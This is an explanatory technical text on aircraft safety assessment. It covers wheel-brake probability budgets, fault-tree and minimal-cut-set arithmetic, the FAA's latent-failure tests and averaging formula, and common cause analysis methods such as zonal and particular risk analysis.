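Loss of all wheel braking is assigned the probability limit for hazardous conditions. The illustrative hazard table in the previous section rated the loss of all deceleration during landing, without warning, as catastrophic. An aircraft that loses only its wheel brakes may still have thrust reversers and spoilers to slow it.

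### A numerical budget for the brakes

The limit is stated per hour, but braking matters for only a few moments of a five-hour flight. For conditions that arise only in certain phases of flight, the FAA applies the limit per flight and does not let companies average the risk over the flight's duration. The limit for loss of all wheel braking is therefore 10⁻⁷ per flight.

Older requirements can be looser. Leveson's *Applying Systems Thinking to Safety Requirements* quotes one that limits unwanted braking of all wheels after V1 to 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, which is 10⁻⁹ per hour multiplied by a five-hour flight. The 2024 circular would call for 10⁻⁹ per flight, which is five times stricter.

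The budget below shows how engineers might divide the limit for loss of all wheel braking. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not SAE's. The budget assumes a control unit with two channels, either of which can run the brakes alone.

| Event | Limit per flight | How the limit divides |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of all wheel braking | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ for losing both circuits, 3 × 10⁻⁸ for parts they share, 2 × 10⁻⁸ in reserve |
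| Loss of both circuits | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | Green (1 × 10⁻⁴) multiplied by blue (5 × 10⁻⁴) |
| Loss of the green circuit | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ for hydraulic supply, 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the control unit, 2 × 10⁻⁵ for valves and wiring |
| Loss of the control unit | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻³ for each channel, multiplied together, plus 5 × 10⁻⁶ for anything that disables both |
| Loss of the blue circuit | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻² each for pump and accumulator, multiplied together, plus 4 × 10⁻⁴ for valves and linkages |

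The company that makes the control unit only has to show that a channel fails on no more than one flight in 200, which it can test, and never has to demonstrate a probability of one in ten million. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, so engineers have to justify that assumption separately.

Suppose the supplier then reports that a channel will fail on one flight in 100. The probability of losing the control unit rises to about 1.05 × 10⁻⁴, and that of losing the green circuit to 1.75 × 10⁻⁴. Even with the whole reserve used, the total is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷, which is over the limit. The engineers could demand a better channel or add a third one. They could also tighten the limit for the blue circuit to 4 × 10⁻⁴, which brings the total back to exactly 10⁻⁷ but leaves no reserve.

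A budget like this covers only failures that have a rate. In a 2014 report, Leveson and colleagues at MIT used the ARP4761 brake example to compare the SAE process with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that looks for unsafe control actions instead of failed parts. The report, as quoted in *A comparison of STPA and ARP 4761*, concluded that STPA identified hazards the SAE process had omitted, particularly in software, human factors and operations. Fleming, Thomas and Leveson (2015), in *A Comparison of SAE ARP 4761 and STPA Safety Assessment Processes*, likewise argue that the SAE process has limited effectiveness for complex modern designs. If they are right, a brake system could be unsafe even if it met every number in the table.

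### Design techniques and what they cost

When a design does not meet its probability limit, engineers use the techniques in the FAA's list. Each technique makes some failures less likely or less harmful, but has drawbacks and sometimes introduces new failures.

Redundancy gives the brakes a second circuit in case the first fails. It adds weight and cost, and an airline with two pumps per aircraft instead of one will have to repair a pump about twice as often. The extra parts can also apply the brakes when they shouldn't. In their analysis, Bozzano and colleagues found that the earliest design, with one circuit and one control unit, was less likely to brake a single wheel unintentionally than the later, redundant designs. They attribute this to differences in the components and their reliability, so it may not hold for other brake systems.

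Separation keeps one failure from causing another. Engineers can run the green and blue pipes along different routes and put the computers in different places. This takes up space, which is scarce near a landing gear, and requires longer pipes and cables.

Monitoring lets a system detect a fault and switch to a backup or warn the crew. But if a monitor reports a fault in a healthy control unit, the aircraft loses its normal brakes, and if it misses a real fault, the crew may keep trusting a failed system. The FAA therefore asks companies to detect as many real failures as possible while minimising false alarms.

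Checkability means that a mechanic, a pilot or an automatic test can find out whether a part still works. In one of the FAA's examples, a latent failure occurs four times in a million hours and the part is checked every 1,000 hours. The probability that the failure is present can then reach 4 in 1,000, above the limit of 1 in 1,000. Checking every 250 hours would meet the limit but require four times as many checks. The FAA prefers reliable monitoring to periodic checks wherever monitoring is practical. It also warns that complex or invasive checks on the flight line make maintenance mistakes more likely.

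Designers can also limit the damage a failure does. A hydraulic fuse in a brake line closes when fluid escapes too fast, so one burst pipe doesn't drain the whole circuit. But a fuse can also close when there is no leak and disable a working brake. Limits on an automatic system's actions involve a similar trade-off, because they restrict useful actions as well as harmful ones. Boeing originally limited how far MCAS could move the stabiliser at a time, which reduced the effect of a wrong command. It gave up much of that protection when it raised the limit for use at low speed.

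### How the analysis changed the brakes

AIR6110 describes four successive versions of the brake system. The first had one hydraulic circuit and one control unit. The preliminary system safety assessment showed that this was not enough, so the second version had two circuits and two control units. Engineers then looked for a design that would meet the same safety requirements but be cheaper and easier to maintain. In the third version, they replaced the two control units with a single unit containing two channels.

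When they checked the third version against its requirements, they found that it violated the requirement that the operating modes exclude each other. In the fourth version, they added a signal to the selector valve showing whether the control unit was working properly, and they moved the accumulator from downstream of the valve to upstream. The valve could not shut off the accumulator's pressure when the accumulator was downstream, on the brake side, so an accumulator fault could apply the brakes without a command.

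Bozzano and colleagues described each part's behaviour and possible failures in a formal language, then used software to search for combinations of failures that would violate the requirements. They found that the second version already had the misplaced accumulator, a fact AIR6110 does not mention. The engineers in SAE's example had therefore compared the costs of control units on a design with a safety flaw. Bozzano and colleagues created a corrected second version to show that the flaw could have been found before the comparison. They also had to ask brake specialists for information that AIR6110 omits as assumed knowledge.

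In the fourth version, the software found no single failure that would cause the loss of all wheel braking, but it found six pairs of failures that would. It calculated the probability of that loss as about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is only a lower bound because the search ran out of time before covering all the larger combinations. The model also gave the accumulator an unlimited supply of pressure, which makes emergency braking seem more reliable than it would be.

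The result for unwanted braking of a single wheel looks much worse. The software found nine single failures that could cause it and calculated a probability of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, although the requirement is that it be extremely improbable. But Bozzano and colleagues left the phase of flight out of the model, so the model did not restrict the condition to takeoff. The numbers are useful for comparing the versions, but they don't show whether any version would meet the rule.

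The model also did not represent where the parts sit in the aircraft, which limits the comparison between the second and third versions. Their fault trees were identical, which suggests that the cheaper control unit was just as safe. But two channels in one unit share a location, whereas two separate units can go in different places. Bozzano and colleagues acknowledge that in very rare situations the shared location could cause both channels to fail together.

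## Calculating the probability of a combination of faults

In the brake budget, engineers multiplied the probabilities of some failures and added those of others. They draw a fault tree of the failure condition to work out which operation applies where. The tree also shows which failures could cause the condition on their own, so it is useful even before the probabilities are known.

### Drawing the tree

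The failure condition goes at the top of the fault tree and is called the top event. Engineers write its direct causes underneath and join them to it with a gate. An OR gate means that any one of the causes is enough, and an AND gate means that all of them have to happen. Engineers then do the same for each cause until they reach events they don't need to break down further, usually failures of single parts. These are called basic events, and engineers can take many of them from a failure modes and effects analysis.

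Here is a fault tree for an invented brake system, simpler than the S18's. The system has a green circuit with one pump and a blue circuit with a pump and an accumulator. Both circuits pass through one selector valve, which can jam in a position that blocks both.

- All wheel braking is lost (AND)
  - The green circuit is lost (OR)
    - The green pump fails (G)
    - The selector valve jams (V)
  - The blue circuit is lost (OR)
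    - The selector valve jams (V)
    - The blue circuit has no pressure (AND)
      - The blue pump fails (B)
      - The accumulator fails (C)

A basic event can also be a circumstance. The FAA lists probabilities that companies may use without further proof, such as 1.5 in 10,000 flights for a rejected takeoff. For conditions the aircraft is designed to meet, such as flying on instruments in cloud, companies should usually assume a probability of 1. Some of the listed figures differ widely. For flight conditions that call for a stall warning, the list gives 1 in 100 flights, from service observations, and 4 in a million flights, from a study by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Switching from the first figure to the second would divide the calculated probability of every combination containing that event by 2,500.

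### Reducing the tree to minimal cut sets

A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. It is minimal if none of its events can be left out. Engineers find the minimal cut sets by treating the tree as algebra, with a plus sign for OR and a multiplication sign for AND. The brake tree becomes:

(G + V) × (V + B × C)

Multiplied out, this gives four combinations: G × V, G × B × C, V × V and V × B × C. The third is just V, because a valve that has jammed has jammed. If V is enough alone, the combinations that contain V and something else are superfluous. Two minimal cut sets remain:

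- V
- G × B × C

The system has two circuits and an AND gate at the top of its tree, but one jammed valve still disables all the brakes. If losing all the brakes were catastrophic, the ban on single failures would rule out this design. Real trees can have thousands of cut sets, and engineers use software to find them. The combinations of failures that Bozzano and colleagues searched for in the S18's brakes were minimal cut sets.

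### The probability of one failure

If a part fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it fails within t hours is 1 − e^(−λt). When this probability is small, it is very close to λt, so engineers usually just multiply the rate by the time. This approximation is never too low, and it is about half a percent too high at λt = 0.01 and about 5% too high at λt = 0.1.

The FAA wants engineers to use a part's failure rate from the middle of its life, after early defects have shown up and before it wears out. If the rate changes during a flight, engineers multiply the rate in each phase by the length of the phase and add the results. For example, a part might fail at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour during half an hour of takeoff and landing, and 10⁻⁶ per hour during two hours of cruise. Its probability of failing on that flight is 5 × 10⁻⁶ plus 2 × 10⁻⁶, or 7 × 10⁻⁶.

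The calculation uses the exposure time, which runs from when the part is known to work until it is next known to work. PTC, which sells fault tree software, covers the usual cases in its help page *SAE Fault Tree Calculations*. If a part is known to work at the start of a flight and is in use throughout, its exposure time is the length of the flight. If it is used in only one phase and is tested just before, the exposure time is shorter. If its failure would be latent, the exposure time is the interval between checks. An automatic monitor can shorten the exposure time, but the monitor can fail too. Even if it detects every failure of the part, the exposure time is the interval between tests of the monitor.

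The FAA asks for exposure to be stated in flights when failures depend on the number of flights rather than the hours flown, as they might for a part that moves only on landing.

### Why the average for a latent failure is about half the maximum

Suppose that a part's failures are latent, and that a mechanic checks it every T hours and repairs it if necessary. Just after a check, the part is known to work, so the probability that it has failed is zero. The probability then rises in a nearly straight line, reaching about λt after t hours and about λT just before the next check, after which it returns to zero. A graph of the probability looks like the teeth of a saw. Because each rise is nearly straight, the average probability is about half the peak, or λT/2.

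In the FAA's example of a part checked every 1,000 hours, the probability of a latent failure reaches 0.004 just before the check. The average over all flights is about 0.002.

*Probability for Regulatory Requirements*, an article on the mathematics website MathPages, derives this result flight by flight. If there are N flights of τ hours each between checks, the average probability that the part has failed by the end of a flight is λτ(N + 1)/2. This is almost exactly half the maximum when there are hundreds of flights between checks, but five-eighths of the maximum when there are only four.

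When mechanics check for two latent failures at the same time and at the same interval, the average probability that both are present is a third of its maximum. Multiplying the two separate averages, each half of its own maximum, would give only a quarter, because it ignores that both probabilities are high at the same time, just before the shared check. If mechanics checked the parts alternately, half an interval apart, the average would fall to about a fifth of that maximum. This would reduce the risk from this pair by roughly 40% with the same number of checks.

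### From cut sets to a probability per flight hour

With a probability for each basic event, engineers can calculate the probability of the top event.

1. Within each minimal cut set, multiply the probabilities of the events. This is valid only if the failures are independent.
2. Add the results for all the cut sets.
3. If the probability changes from flight to flight because of latent failures, average it over the flights.
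4. Divide by the length of the average flight.

The sum in the second step is slightly too high because it counts a flight twice if two cut sets occur on it. An exact formula exists, but MathPages points out that it has more than a billion terms for just 30 cut sets. The simple sum errs on the safe side, and the difference is negligible for rare failures.

For a pair made up of a latent failure L and an active failure A, meaning one that comes to light on the flight in which it happens, the four steps reduce to a short formula:

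average probability per flight hour ≈ λ(A) × λ(L) × T/2

The flight length cancels out. Doubling the interval between checks doubles the risk.

An average flight is not always a good model. The FAA gives the example of a fluid leak, which may become critical only on flights longer than average. In such cases, engineers have to use a model that accurately represents the longer flights. For twin-engine aircraft approved to fly far from an airport, they have to consider the maximum flight time with the longest diversion.

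### The FAA's seven cut sets

The FAA works through an example in an appendix to its 2024 circular. It concerns an unnamed catastrophic failure condition on an aircraft whose flights last 2.5 hours. Ten basic events can contribute to the condition. Events with labels beginning with A are active, and those with labels beginning with L are latent.

| Failure | Rate per hour | Exposure time in hours | Probability |
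|---|---|---|---|
| A001 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A002 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A003 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 | 1.625 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A004 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A005 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| L001 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 4 × 10⁻³ |
| L002 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 100 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| L003 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| L004 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| L005 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 10 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |

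The circular's table contains misprints. In places it gives the failure rates of L003 and L005 as 1 × 10⁶ per hour, but the resulting probabilities are correct only for 1 × 10⁻⁶. It also labels some probabilities per flight as probabilities per hour. The calculations here start from the failure rates.

The fault tree has seven minimal cut sets.

| Cut set | Failures | Probability per flight |
|---|---|---|
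| 1 | A001 and L001 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 2 | A002 and L003 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 3 | A004 and L003 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 4 | A004 and L005 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 5 | A002 and A005 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 6 | A003 and L004 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹² |
| 7 | A002, L001 and L002 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Total | | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ |

Dividing the total by 2.5 hours gives about 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, just under the limit of 10⁻⁹. In addition, no single failure causes the condition. Before 2024, the American rule would have required little more.

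The result is also conservative because the example uses each latent failure's probability just before its check. Averaging over all the flights between checks would reduce the total to about 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

### Two tests for pairs that contain a latent failure

The 2024 rule's two tests for catastrophic pairs cover any pair in which a failure could stay latent for more than one flight. In a fault tree, engineers apply the tests to groups of cut sets.

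For the first test, analysts take each active failure and add up the probabilities of all the latent failures paired with it. The sum may not exceed 1 in 1,000. For the second, they take each latent failure, assume it has already happened, and add up the rates of all the active failures that would then cause the catastrophe. This sum must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ per flight hour or less.

| Failure in common | Failures paired with it | Sum | Limit | Result |
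|---|---|---|---|---|
| A001 | L001 | 4 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻³ | Fails |
| A002 | L003 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻³ | Passes |
| A003 | L004 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻³ | Passes |
| A004 | L003, L005 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 × 10⁻³ | Passes |
| L001 | A001 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | About 10⁻⁵ per hour | Passes |
| L003 | A002, A004 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | About 10⁻⁵ per hour | Fails |
| L004 | A003 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | About 10⁻⁵ per hour | Passes |
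| L005 | A004 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour | About 10⁻⁵ per hour | Passes |

Cut set 1 fails because L001 is too likely to be present. Cut sets 2 and 3 fail because, once L003 has happened, either A002 or A004 would destroy the aircraft, and one of them is too likely to follow. Cut sets 4 and 6 pass both tests. The tests do not apply to cut set 5, which has no latent failure, or to cut set 7, which needs three failures.

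Cut set 3 fails only because L003 is also paired with A002, so the rates of A002 and A004 are added together. A004's rate alone is exactly 10⁻⁵ per hour, which would pass. Cut set 2 is closer to passing than the FAA's table suggests. The table marks it as failing because A002's rate is above 10⁻⁵, but elsewhere in the circular the FAA says that a factor of two can still count as "on the order of" for this class of probability. A002's rate alone, 2 × 10⁻⁵, would be just within that allowance, but the combined rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ exceeds it.

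### What the average conceals

The overall average was acceptable even though three of the seven cut sets failed. This can happen with multiplication because a very small number can offset one that is too large.

In cut set 1, the design appears to tolerate a poor backup because A001 is so rare. L001 is present on about 0.2% of flights on average, so about two aircraft in the hypothetical fleet of 1,000 would be flying with it at any given time. If A001 then occurred on either aircraft, the result would be catastrophic. Their safety would depend on the claim that A001 happens only once in ten million hours. If the true rate were 100 times higher, the combination of A001 and L001 alone would have a probability of 10⁻⁷ per flight.

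By contrast, very few flights take place with L003 failed, but on those flights the risk of catastrophe is 3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about 30,000 times the limit for the condition as a whole. The average risk is low only because it includes all the aircraft on which L003 is working.

The FAA calls this second kind of risk "specific risk", as opposed to the average risk that the older rule controlled. It cites the loss of Lauda Air Flight 004, which it attributes to a latent failure combined with one other failure in the thrust reverser system. Afterwards, regulators required a third lock on the reversers, so that the same accident would take three failures.

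The two problems in the example need different fixes. Checking for L001 every 250 hours would bring cut set 1 within the limit. Checking for L003 more often would do little for cut sets 2 and 3, because the second test assumes that L003 has already happened. The exception is a check before every flight, because L003 could then stay latent for at most one flight and the tests would not apply. Otherwise, the engineers would have to make A002 and A004 rarer or add another barrier.

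The company must still eliminate a latent failure in a larger cut set, such as L002 in cut set 7, as far as practical or minimise the time it can go unnoticed. The FAA originally proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000 for all latent failures that could contribute to a hazardous or catastrophic condition. Garmin, which makes avionics, objected that the limit would apply however many other failures had to happen first. The FAA moved the limit to the circular, where meeting it is one acceptable way to show that the company has minimised the latency. At Garmin's request, the FAA also exempted systems that would meet the hazardous and catastrophic requirements even if the latent failure had already happened. The European rule has no such exemption.

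### When to use another kind of model

A dependence diagram contains the same logic as a fault tree but shows what keeps a function working. Engineers draw the parts as boxes along lines across the page, and the function works as long as an unbroken path runs through working parts. Boxes on the same line correspond to an OR gate, since losing any one of them breaks the path. Parallel lines with one box each correspond to an AND gate, because the function fails only if all the boxes do.

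A dependence diagram and a fault tree give the same cut sets and use the same arithmetic, so the choice depends largely on which is easier to check. In the invented brake system, the diagram would show the two circuits as parallel paths that meet at the selector valve, and a reader would see at once that both depend on it. The diagram is less suited to a malfunction such as unwanted braking, where the problem isn't a broken path.

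The FAA recommends a Markov model when repairs depend on which combination of parts has failed, because neither drawing handles such repairs well. Engineers list the states the system can be in, such as "both parts working" or "only the first part failed", and the rates at which failures and repairs move it from one state to another. They then calculate how likely each state is over time.

MathPages describes a case that needs this treatment. Two parts can each fail unnoticed, but if both have failed, the crew notice and mechanics repair them before the next flight. Each part fails once in a million hours, flights last nine hours, and nobody checks the parts separately for 8,000 flights (72,000 hours). A fault tree that gave both parts an exposure time of 72,000 hours would treat the double failure as if it could also go unnoticed for years, giving an average probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴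 per flight hour. Because the double failure lasts for only one flight, a Markov calculation with the same values gives about 7 × 10⁻⁸, so the fault tree overstates the probability by a factor of about 2,700.

The drawback of a Markov model is that it grows quickly as parts are added. Two parts that can each be working or failed have four possible combinations, and ten parts have 1,024. The FAA warns that a Markov model often becomes more complex than the fault tree it replaces. Engineers can reduce the work by using a fault tree to find the cut sets and building small Markov models only for those that need them.

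### The dispute over the FAA's averaging formula

Appendix F of the 2024 circular sets out how to calculate the average probability per flight hour. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B*, whose author says he helped write ARP4761A, calls the final version incoherent. According to the article, the FAA published a sound draft in 2022, and a commenter asked for worked examples. The FAA added none but rewrote the formulas after the comment period had closed.

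The main complaint is about the third step, in which engineers average the probability over all the flights between checks. The text of the appendix describes this correctly: calculate the probability for each flight, add the results, and divide by the number of flights. For a part whose state is unknown at the start of a flight, however, the final formula is:

[P(prior) + (1 − P(prior)) × P(new)] / N

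P(prior) is the probability that the part had already failed before the flight, P(new) is the probability that a working part fails during it, and N is the number of flights. The formula divides the probability for one unspecified flight by N and contains no sum.

The criticism of this formula is correct, as failure L001 from the earlier example shows. If each flight lasts 2.5 hours, there are 400 flights between checks, and the average probability that L001 is present is about 2 × 10⁻³. The FAA's formula gives the last of those flights a probability of 0.004 divided by 400, or 10⁻⁵, which is 200 times lower than that average. It gives the first flight a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 80,000 times lower.

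The figure for the last flight is the probability that L001 newly fails on any given flight, and MathPages suspects that this is what the FAA was trying to define. The circular offers some support for that reading, since it defines average probability per flight hour by the number of times a condition is predicted to occur.

But the number of new failures is a poor measure of the danger from a latent failure. In an example from the article, a latent condition arises seven times over a fleet's life and leaves the aircraft one failure away from catastrophe. If mechanics find it after 10 flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights in that state. If they find it after 10,000 flights, the fleet makes 70,000. The risk is 1,000 times greater in the second case, even though the condition arises equally often in both. The FAA's own limit of 1 in 1,000 also applies to the probability that a latent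 failure is present, so the formula conflicts with the rule it is meant to support.

Engineers can still use the published circular to show compliance, although MathPages concludes that nobody can. The formula for parts known to work at the start of each flight still includes the sum. For latent failures, an engineer who follows the written description instead of the faulty formula will also get the right answer. The faulty formula doesn't affect the seven-cut-set example because that example multiplies each failure rate by the full exposure time.

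The mistake matters most for conditions that are latent as a whole, such as the unnoticed loss of a protective function. The article notes that many of these are classed as major, so the special tests for catastrophic pairs don't cover them. The mistake could also matter if someone used the formula's result in a larger calculation. In cut set 1, for example, it would reduce the average from about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight to 2.5 × 10⁻¹². MathPages suggests that companies propose the formula from the 2022 draft, which it says matches the European guidance. The circular is voluntary, so they can do this if the FAA agrees.

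The article also disputes how the FAA treats conditions that matter only in certain phases of flight. As with the S18's brakes, the FAA applies the limit per flight, then converts the result to a probability per hour by dividing by one hour, however long the flight is. MathPages would divide by the average flight length, as for any other condition. Airliners cruise at similar speeds, so the probability of a catastrophe per flight, divided by the flight's length in hours, is roughly proportional to deaths per passenger mile. On that measure, an accident on landing counts the same as one during cruise.

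Dividing by the flight length makes sense if the aim is to limit deaths per mile, but the FAA does not want hours of cruise to lower the calculated risk per hour when the danger is concentrated in the landing. Its method is five times stricter for an aircraft with five-hour flights, and slightly more lenient for one whose flights last less than an hour. MathPages says the European guidance has no such exception. If so, the same brakes could pass in Europe and fail in the United States.

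### Common mistakes

Engineers can easily choose the wrong exposure time. PTC gives the example of a part that is tested every 20 flights and assigns it a worst-case exposure of 20 flight hours, which is right only if each flight lasts one hour. For the 2.5-hour flights in the FAA's example, the exposure would be 50 hours, so the calculated probability would be 2.5 times too low. The same mistake for two latent failures in a cut set would make the result more than six times too low. Using the flight time for a latent failure can cause a larger error. With 2.5 hours in place of 1,000, L001 would appear 400 times less likely than it is.

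A check also has to show that the part works. If a mechanic tests only one of a valve's two functions, the exposure time for the other continues to run. The FAA notes that some latent failures are discovered only when a workshop has removed, repaired and tested the equipment. Engineers may use the average time between such removals as the exposure time only if they can show that the removals happen often enough.

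Another mistake is to multiply through an AND gate when the same event appears on both sides of it. Suppose that, in the invented brake system, the probability per flight is 10⁻⁴ for a failure of the green pump, 10⁻⁵ for a jammed selector valve, and 10⁻² each for failures of the blue pump and the accumulator. An engineer who works up the tree gate by gate gets 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ for the loss of each circuit. Multiplying these gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ for the loss of all braking, which is below the S18's limit of 10⁻⁷ per flight. But a jammed valve disables both circuits by itself, so the correct total is about 10⁻⁵, roughly 800 times the engineer's result and 100 times the limit. Software that reduces the tree to minimal cut sets avoids the mistake, provided that the valve has the same name in both branches. If two teams drew the branches and named the valve differently, the software would treat it as two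 independent valves.

Engineers also have to consider the order of failures. Suppose a monitor shuts down a control channel when the channel gives a wrong command. The combination of failures is dangerous only if the monitor fails first, because a working monitor would shut down the faulty channel. When both are known to work at the start of a flight, either order is about equally likely, so the probability of the dangerous sequence is half the product of the two failure probabilities. For three failures that must happen in one particular order, it is a sixth of the product of the three. Ignoring the order makes the system look less safe than it is, and the company may add equipment it doesn't need.

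Taking credit for the order of the failures when it isn't justified is more dangerous. If the monitor's failures are latent and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, the monitor failed first on almost every flight where both it and the system it monitors have failed. The engineer should still use the average probability that the monitor has failed, which is half its maximum. Halving the result again for the order would understate the probability of the combination by half.

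## Checking that the failures are independent

To find the probability that two parts both fail, engineers multiply the probability that one fails by the probability that the other fails given that the first has failed. If the failures are independent, the second probability is the other part's ordinary failure probability, which engineers can get from service records. If one event can disable both parts, the second probability may be close to 1, in which case multiplying the two ordinary probabilities gives a result that is far too low.

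The FAA counts multiple failures as a single failure unless the company can show that they are independent. The company also has to rule out any common cause, a single event or error that could disable both a part and whatever is supposed to contain its failure. The FAA's examples include leaking fluids, the loss of a power supply, a sensor that feeds several systems, and mistakes in requirements, manufacture or maintenance.

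### What a small shared fraction does to the result

Suppose that two channels each fail on one flight in 10,000. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on one flight in 100 million (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸). But suppose that 1% of each channel's failures have a cause that makes both channels fail. Such a cause occurs on one flight in a million (0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶). Independent double failures add only about 10⁻⁸, so the total probability is about 1.01 × 10⁻⁶ per flight, roughly 100 times what it would be if all failures were independent.

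This calculation is called the beta-factor model, after the symbol β for the shared fraction. For two channels that each fail with probability p:

probability of losing both ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The model comes from reliability work in the nuclear industry and is not part of the SAE texts. PTC's *Common Cause Analysis* shows how to put a shared cause into a fault tree. An OR gate replaces each channel's basic event, and its inputs are the channel's own failure and the shared failure. When engineers reduce the tree, the shared event appears as a minimal cut set by itself.

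Adding a third channel would lower the probability that all the channels fail independently to 10⁻¹². But in the simplest version of the model, a shared cause disables every channel, so the total probability of losing them all stays at about 10⁻⁶. More detailed models distinguish causes that disable two channels from those that disable all of them.

Service records show the same pattern. *Common Cause Failures* (2008), course notes from the safety consultancy R.G.W. Cherry & Associates, gives figures for an unnamed airliner with three electrical channels. Each channel failed on about 9.5 flights in 10,000. If the failures were independent, all three would fail together on about 8.6 flights in ten billion, but the actual frequency was several hundred times higher. The consultancy attributes part of the gap to faults that stay hidden until maintenance, but most of it to common causes. In the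 beta-factor model, a gap of that size can arise even if fewer than one in 1,000 channel failures are shared by all three channels.

In the SAE process, engineers look for such causes with three analyses, together called common cause analysis. They start the analyses early in the design and repeat them as the design changes.

### Zonal safety analysis

In a zonal safety analysis, engineers go through the aircraft compartment by compartment and ask how the equipment in each one could affect other equipment nearby. They check the installation against design rules, look for interference between systems, and consider what a mechanic could damage or connect wrongly.

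*On the Use of Qualitative Methods for Common Cause Analysis* (Johansson, Tengroth and Hjelmstedt, 2014) describes how Saab uses the 1996 edition of ARP4761 to check that failures in military aircraft are independent. The engineers divide the aircraft into zones and draw up a checklist from design rules, earlier safety analyses and Saab's own incident database. They list the equipment, wires, pipes and possible contaminants in each zone. A group then inspects the zone and decides whether to accept the installation or change it. The group includes specialists in safety, installation, the fuselage and the systems concerned. It always includes a flight safety investigator and someone from the department of survivability.

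Saab used to inspect the first aircraft it built, but by then much of the equipment was hard to see and changes were expensive, so it now starts with three-dimensional drawings. Its engineers found batteries too close to a fuel tank, coolant pipes running through the fuel tanks, and hydraulic pipes that shared a clamping point although their systems were meant to be separate. They once treated the whole aircraft as a single zone, because wires in different compartments can have only a thin wall between them.

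Drawings show where a cable should run, but the FAA warns that installers also make decisions about routing, supports and clearances. Inspectors therefore need to look at the finished aircraft as well as the drawings.

### Particular risk analysis

A particular risk is an event outside the systems under study that could damage several of them, such as a fire, a burst tyre, a bird strike or lightning. For each risk, engineers work out what it could reach and check whether it would disable parts that the fault trees treat as independent. They do this while they can still move equipment. They record each risk's effects and often add a requirement to shield, separate or reroute something. Saab put these risks on the checklist for its zone inspections.

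Engineers need a model of the debris from a burst tyre. R.G.W. Cherry & Associates describe one in which a square of tread as wide as the tyre flies off at landing speed, within 10 degrees of vertical. One manufacturer assumes 15 degrees and a piece weighing up to 3 kilograms, which would expose a brake pipe 12 degrees off vertical that the first model treats as safe. The firm advises companies to consult the aviation authority and the aircraft's manufacturer about such assumptions.

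European rules require an airliner to survive hitting a four-pound bird at cruising speed. According to the course notes, aircraft in Europe hit birds about 3.5 times per 10,000 takeoffs and landings, and fewer than 1% of the strikes involve birds heavier than four pounds. But engineers can't square the strike rate to find the chance of losing two engines, because birds fly in flocks and one flock can hit both. A single bird can also damage two parts. In November 2004, a bird probably broke one nose-wheel steering cable on a Boeing 737-400 during takeoff and jammed the other. When it landed, its nose wheels were turned to the left, and full rudder could not keep the aircraft straight.

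### Common mode analysis

Common mode analysis begins with the fault tree. Every AND gate depends on a claim that the failures below it are independent, and the engineers check each claim against a list of things the parts might share. Johansson and colleagues list power and air supplies, software, connectors, materials, manufacturer, location, wire routing and environment. Saab does one analysis for each subsystem and another for the whole aircraft. The aircraft-level analysis covers combinations of failures that no single subsystem team would see, such as losing both steering and braking on landing. For each claim, the engineers record either that it holds or what has to change.

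Identical parts can fail together because they age at the same rate. In an example from the course notes, a component's failure rate rises from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour over 10,000 hours. If both channels still have their original component, the chance of losing both on a one-hour flight rises by a factor of 6.25. A mechanic can also make the same mistake in both channels. Before one test flight, somebody set two microswitches wrongly, one in each channel of the stall recovery system, and the system pushed the control column forward just after takeoff. Channels can also share the same software, though the process deals with that mainly through development assurance.

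Using different kinds of equipment gives some protection against failures with a common cause. The BAe 146 airliner, for example, has two generators driven by the engines, one driven by an auxiliary power unit, one driven by hydraulics, and a battery. The consultancy notes that variety adds weight, raises cost or reduces performance, so designers usually have to use similar equipment in every channel.

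Saab's worked example shows how hard it can be to judge the claim that no single failure would prevent both manual and automatic activation of the emergency battery. The engineers found that two circuit breakers used the same technology and came from the same manufacturer. They accepted the claim because the supplier's failure analysis covered manufacturing defects and the failure rates met the requirements. But the failure rate of one breaker does not measure how often a bad batch would disable both. The example also lists a faulty battery as a cause of both activation failures, yet it reports no common items. The engineers may have dealt with the battery in another part of the tree, but an assessor should ask whether they did.

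### Cascading effects analysis

Failures can also spread from one part to the next. For example, losing a power supply might stop a cooling fan, and the computer it cooled might then overheat and shut down, leaving another computer with all the work. In a cascading effects analysis, engineers start from one initial failure and follow its consequences through every system that depends on the failed item. They then grade the combined effect.

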